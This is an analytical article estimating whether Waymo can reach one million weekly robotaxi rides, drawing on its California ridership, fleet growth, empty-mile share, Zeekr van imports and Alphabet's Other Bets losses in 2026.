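Alphabet has said little about ridership since the spring. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Waymo had passed 500,000 weekly rides and was operating in 11 cities (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). In his prepared remarks three months later, he discussed Waymo's new van but gave no ride figure (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In October he said Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles, according to a Chinese business news report (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

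The mileage milestone was already out of date, since Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June and another 33.3 million in California over the next three months, for a total of more than 300 million. It also doesn't show how many rides Waymo was giving in the fall.

Neither Waymo nor Alphabet appears to have repeated, changed or withdrawn the goal since February. Waymo announced 400,000 and 500,000 weekly rides less than two months apart, then went more than eight months without a new national figure. It would probably have announced reaching 700,000 or 800,000, though the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that growth has been slow.

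Waymo seems to have kept planning for a fleet large enough to meet the goal. In October the news site Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that the company wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

### How many cars a million rides would take

One million rides a week is about 143,000 a day. The number of cars Waymo needs depends on how many rides each car gives, and estimates of that number differ depending on which of the available fleet counts is used.

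| Basis for the rate | Rides per car per day | Cars needed for one million weekly rides |
|---|---|---|
| California in September 2026, using minimum fleet sizes | 24 | About 5,900 |
| 500,000 rides and the fall 2025 count of 3,067 cars | 23 | About 6,100 |
| 500,000 rides and the April 2026 count of 3,791 cars | 19 | About 7,600 |
| 500,000 rides and a round 4,000 cars | 18 | About 8,000 |

The first two rows are probably too optimistic. Herger's September fleet list gives "more than" 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and "more than" 900 in Los Angeles, so the true California rate was below 24. The count of 3,067 was several months old by March. The last row may be too pessimistic, because it combines March's rides with Stumpf's fleet size for October. About 7,000 to 7,600 cars is a reasonable middle estimate.

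Waymo was far short of that. Its driverless fleet grew from 3,791 in the April 20 recall count to 4,488 in the November 19 count, or about 100 cars a month. To have 8,000 in service by December 31, it would have had to add about 3,500 in the six weeks after the November recall. Even the most optimistic row in the table would have required 1,400 more cars in those six weeks.

Waymo could in theory make up for the missing cars by having each car it does have complete more rides. A passenger's ride in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter, which takes 17 minutes at an average speed of 15 mph. In March the average gap between passengers was about 18 minutes. At this pace, a car would need almost 19 hours to complete 32 rides. That leaves five hours a day for charging and cleaning, but customers would have to keep ordering rides late into the night, when there are far fewer customers.

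### Ridership after March

Hubbard calculates the weekly averages below from the company's reports to California.

| 2026 | California rides per week | Freeway rides |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,400 | Available |
| June | About 315,000 | Suspended |
| July and August | About 288,000 | Suspended until late July, then returning gradually |
| September | About 357,000 | Available again |

Hubbard links the summer decline to the freeway suspension, which began in May after Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. The timing fits only partly, because ridership was lower in July and August, when freeway rides were starting to return, than in June, when they were suspended all month. Summer travel habits may have played a part, but the 2025 figures can't show whether Waymo normally has a summer lull, because protests in Los Angeles reduced its ridership that year.

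Waymo's California rides recovered in September to 24% above the July and August average, but that was only 8% above their April peak and 16% above March. At the average pace since March, about 2.5% a month, they would take more than two years to double.

The national total for September can be estimated in three ways:

- California supplied about 62% of Waymo's rides in March. If it had the same share in September, the national total was about 580,000 a week.
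- Herger's list implies that about 1,650 cars were working outside California. At 20 rides a day each, they would have given 231,000 rides a week. Adding California's paid rides gives about 570,000.
- Herger himself estimated four million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week, which would have put Waymo close to its goal. But he assumed that the Bay Area alone accounted for 1.4 million monthly rides, when that is roughly the total for the whole state. With Los Angeles's cars included, his method gives about 580,000 a week.

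These estimates share some data, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the total could have been about 620,000 rides a week. Waymo would then still have needed to add 380,000 weekly rides in three months, after taking 11 months to add the previous 250,000.

Waymo lost its freeway rides again in November, this time in every market, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). California's ridership was 5% lower in June than in April, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Waymo was already so far short of a million weekly rides that a loss of that size wouldn't decide whether it reaches the mark.

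### More cities, but few cars in them

Waymo added cities much faster than rides. Nashville became the eleventh city in April. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October some counts had reached 15, perhaps because they counted San José separately from San Francisco, as Herger did.

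Waymo also opened its service to everyone in Dallas in August (Waymo), then in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, when it also began serving San Antonio's airport (Waymo). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles of service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The areas on Herger's list add up to about 1,600 square miles, so this was an increase of roughly 16%.

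None of this produces many rides without enough cars. In September, Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio each had only "dozens" of cars. If each city had 50 cars and each car gave 20 rides a day, the four cities together would have supplied 28,000 rides a week, less than 3% of the one-million goal.

Spreading cars over a larger area can also make each one less useful. Los Angeles had at least 7.5 cars per square mile in September, the Bay Area about 3.6 and Phoenix about 1.4, while Denver had fewer than two. When cars are far apart, each has to travel farther to its next passenger, and some customers give up because the wait is too long. Waymo's larger service areas should eventually bring in more riders and longer trips, but only if the fleet grows with them.

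The company has also fallen behind its plans for new cities. In February Mawakana expected to begin service during 2026 in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver, but only San Diego and Denver were among the 14 cities open in September. Waymo was serving six cities when it announced its funding round, also in February. It said the money would help it expand into more than 20 others during the year, and by September it had added eight.

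### Nearly half the miles are empty

In the third quarter, Waymo's California cars drove much farther but gave fewer rides. The passenger and empty mileages below are calculated from Hubbard's totals and percentages.

| California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.21 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
| All miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | +4% |
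| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million | +38% |
| Empty miles as a share of the total | 41.1% | 47.9% | +6.8 points |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.8 | 3.9 | +42% |

Some empty miles are unavoidable, but until the summer Waymo had been reducing their share. Passengers were aboard for 45% of its California miles early in the service and for as much as 58% later. By the third quarter, that figure had fallen to about 52%.

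Most of the new empty driving happened when cars had no ride assigned. Those miles rose by 50%, faster than empty miles as a whole, so the distance driven to pickups must have grown by less than 38%. Hubbard suggests three reasons for the increase and notes that the right one can't be determined from the data.

One possible explanation is that Waymo added cars faster than it found customers. This fits the timing best. In July and August, rides fell well below their June level while the fleet kept growing. At the September fleet size, 288,000 rides a week is about 20 per car per day, compared with up to 24 once demand recovered.

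Waymo may also have been preparing to serve new places. Its report to the state listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. But regulators approved that expansion only on August 14, halfway through the quarter. California's cars were each driving about 170 miles a day, so about 280 of them would have had to drive empty all quarter to account for the extra 4.4 million empty miles. Waymo had only dozens of cars in San Diego when service opened there. Preparation probably explains only part of the increase, unless Waymo was using many more cars for it than its published fleet figures suggest.

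The freeway suspension is the weakest of the three explanations. Cars that can't use freeways may take longer to get where they're needed, as Hubbard suggests. But the suspension covered about six weeks of the second quarter and four weeks of the third, after which freeway service gradually returned. It should have affected both quarters, so it can't easily explain such a large difference between them. It could still have contributed indirectly by driving away customers and leaving more cars idle.

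California's fourth-quarter figures should help show whether the main problem was a summer shortage of customers. If it was, the empty share ought to fall with the higher ridership from September onward, though the November freeway ban will complicate the comparison.

How many rides each new car adds depends on whether Waymo has more demand than its current fleet can serve. If it does, doubling the fleet could nearly double the rides. If cars are already idle for lack of customers, the next few thousand will be less busy than the last. At 15 rides a day each, 8,000 cars would complete 840,000 rides a week, short of a million.

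### A fleet in transition

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace, which makes up most of Waymo's fleet, in December 2024, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Waymo was still putting more I-Paces into service well over a year later, so it must have bought a large stock before production ended. It can't keep expanding its fleet with I-Paces, because Jaguar no longer makes them.

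The Jaguar's replacement is the Ojai, an electric van built by Zeekr, part of the Chinese carmaker Geely. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened the van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on August 19. Waymo then had about 300 Ojais in commercial service, according to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). A recall filing in May listed 3,871 Jaguars. If all of those were still in the fleet in November, the other 600 or so vehicles in that month's recall were Ojais.

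Waymo has ordered far more than that. Herger, relaying the New York Post, writes that the company plans to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026. Together with the Jaguars, that would make almost 9,000, enough to exceed the 8,000-vehicle target. But if only about 600 Ojais were in driverless service in November, thousands of the imported vans could end the year without having carried a passenger.

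This suggests that Waymo's immediate bottleneck is getting vans into service rather than buying them. It has to fit each van with sensors and computers, then test it. It also needs depots near its customers with chargers, parking space and cleaners. Any of these could be the main constraint, and Waymo hasn't published enough about its production to show which.

US rules make the Chinese supply line expensive and risky. The government bans imports of Chinese cars that contain connected or autonomous-driving software, so Waymo installs its own driving system in Zeekr's vehicle. Chinese vehicles without such software still face a tariff of 127.5% of their customs value, according to Herger.

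Even so, the Ojai seems to be much cheaper than the Jaguar. Outside estimates that Herger cites put a finished Ojai at $98,000 to $115,000, compared with about $200,000 for a Jaguar robotaxi. Waymo doesn't publish its costs, and it isn't clear exactly what either estimate includes. The more serious danger is that the US government could tighten its rules and cut off the supply of vans entirely. Importing several thousand vans before equipping them gives Waymo some protection against that.

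Waymo also plans to use Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5, which would reduce its dependence on China. Herger reports that people had spotted very few of these cars by October, so they could do little to help Waymo reach its 2026 goal.

To reach Semafor's figure of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, Waymo would have to add about 1,200 a month from November 2026, 12 times its average since April. A million weekly rides would require a much smaller acceleration. If Waymo started from 575,000 weekly rides in September, it would reach a million in the summer of 2027 by resuming the 6.5% monthly growth of the year before March, or in early 2028 by adding 23,000 weekly rides a month, its average over that same period.

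### Can Waymo afford it?

Waymo has enough money for the vans. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October, its first debt financing (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Based on outside estimates of the Ojai's cost, adding 3,500 vehicles to reach 8,000 would cost between $340 million and $400 million. Reaching 20,000 would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, about a tenth of what it raised in February.

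Most of that money came from Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, which contributed $13 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal. Other investors, including Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer, which led the February round, put in about $3 billion. The $126 billion valuation therefore reflects a fairly small investment by outsiders, though Waymo's new lenders, including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, have also decided that it is likely to repay them.

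Waymo's profit or loss is harder to determine because Alphabet reports it only as part of Other Bets, a division that includes several other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million, up 8% from a year earlier, and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion.

Waymo's fares probably account for about a third of that revenue. If California again supplied 62% of its rides, Waymo gave about 6.6 million rides nationally in the quarter. At $19.69 each, Obi's average for Waymo's Bay Area fares, those rides would have brought in $130 million. The estimate is rough because fares vary by city and Uber handles the bookings in Austin and Atlanta.

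The division's slow growth is surprising, given how quickly Waymo was expanding. Waymo's California rides were 53% higher than in the third quarter of 2025, an increase of about 1.4 million. At the same fare, the additional rides would account for the division's entire $28 million increase in revenue. Waymo also grew in other states, so either its average fare fell or another business in the division shrank.

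Reaching a million rides a week wouldn't come close to eliminating the losses. Doubling from 500,000 would add about $510 million a year in fares. Even if the extra rides cost nothing to provide, that is one-fourth of what Other Bets lost in a single quarter. If Waymo was responsible for half of the division's third-quarter loss, it lost about $155 per ride.

But that average includes the cost of research and of opening cities that have barely begun to earn money, so it doesn't mean that each additional ride loses $155. An Ojai giving 20 rides a day at $19.69 would bring in about $144,000 a year. At the estimated prices, that would cover the van's cost in eight to ten months, compared with almost 17 months for a Jaguar. Waymo would also have to pay for electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots and human help, and it hasn't disclosed those costs per car.

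Alphabet can sustain losses of this size for a long time. Its operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion, about 20 times the loss at Other Bets. Its shareholders may be less patient. Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value on October 29, the day after it reported those results. Analysts attributed the fall to its search business, but Hong argues that investors were also reacting badly to how much it spends.
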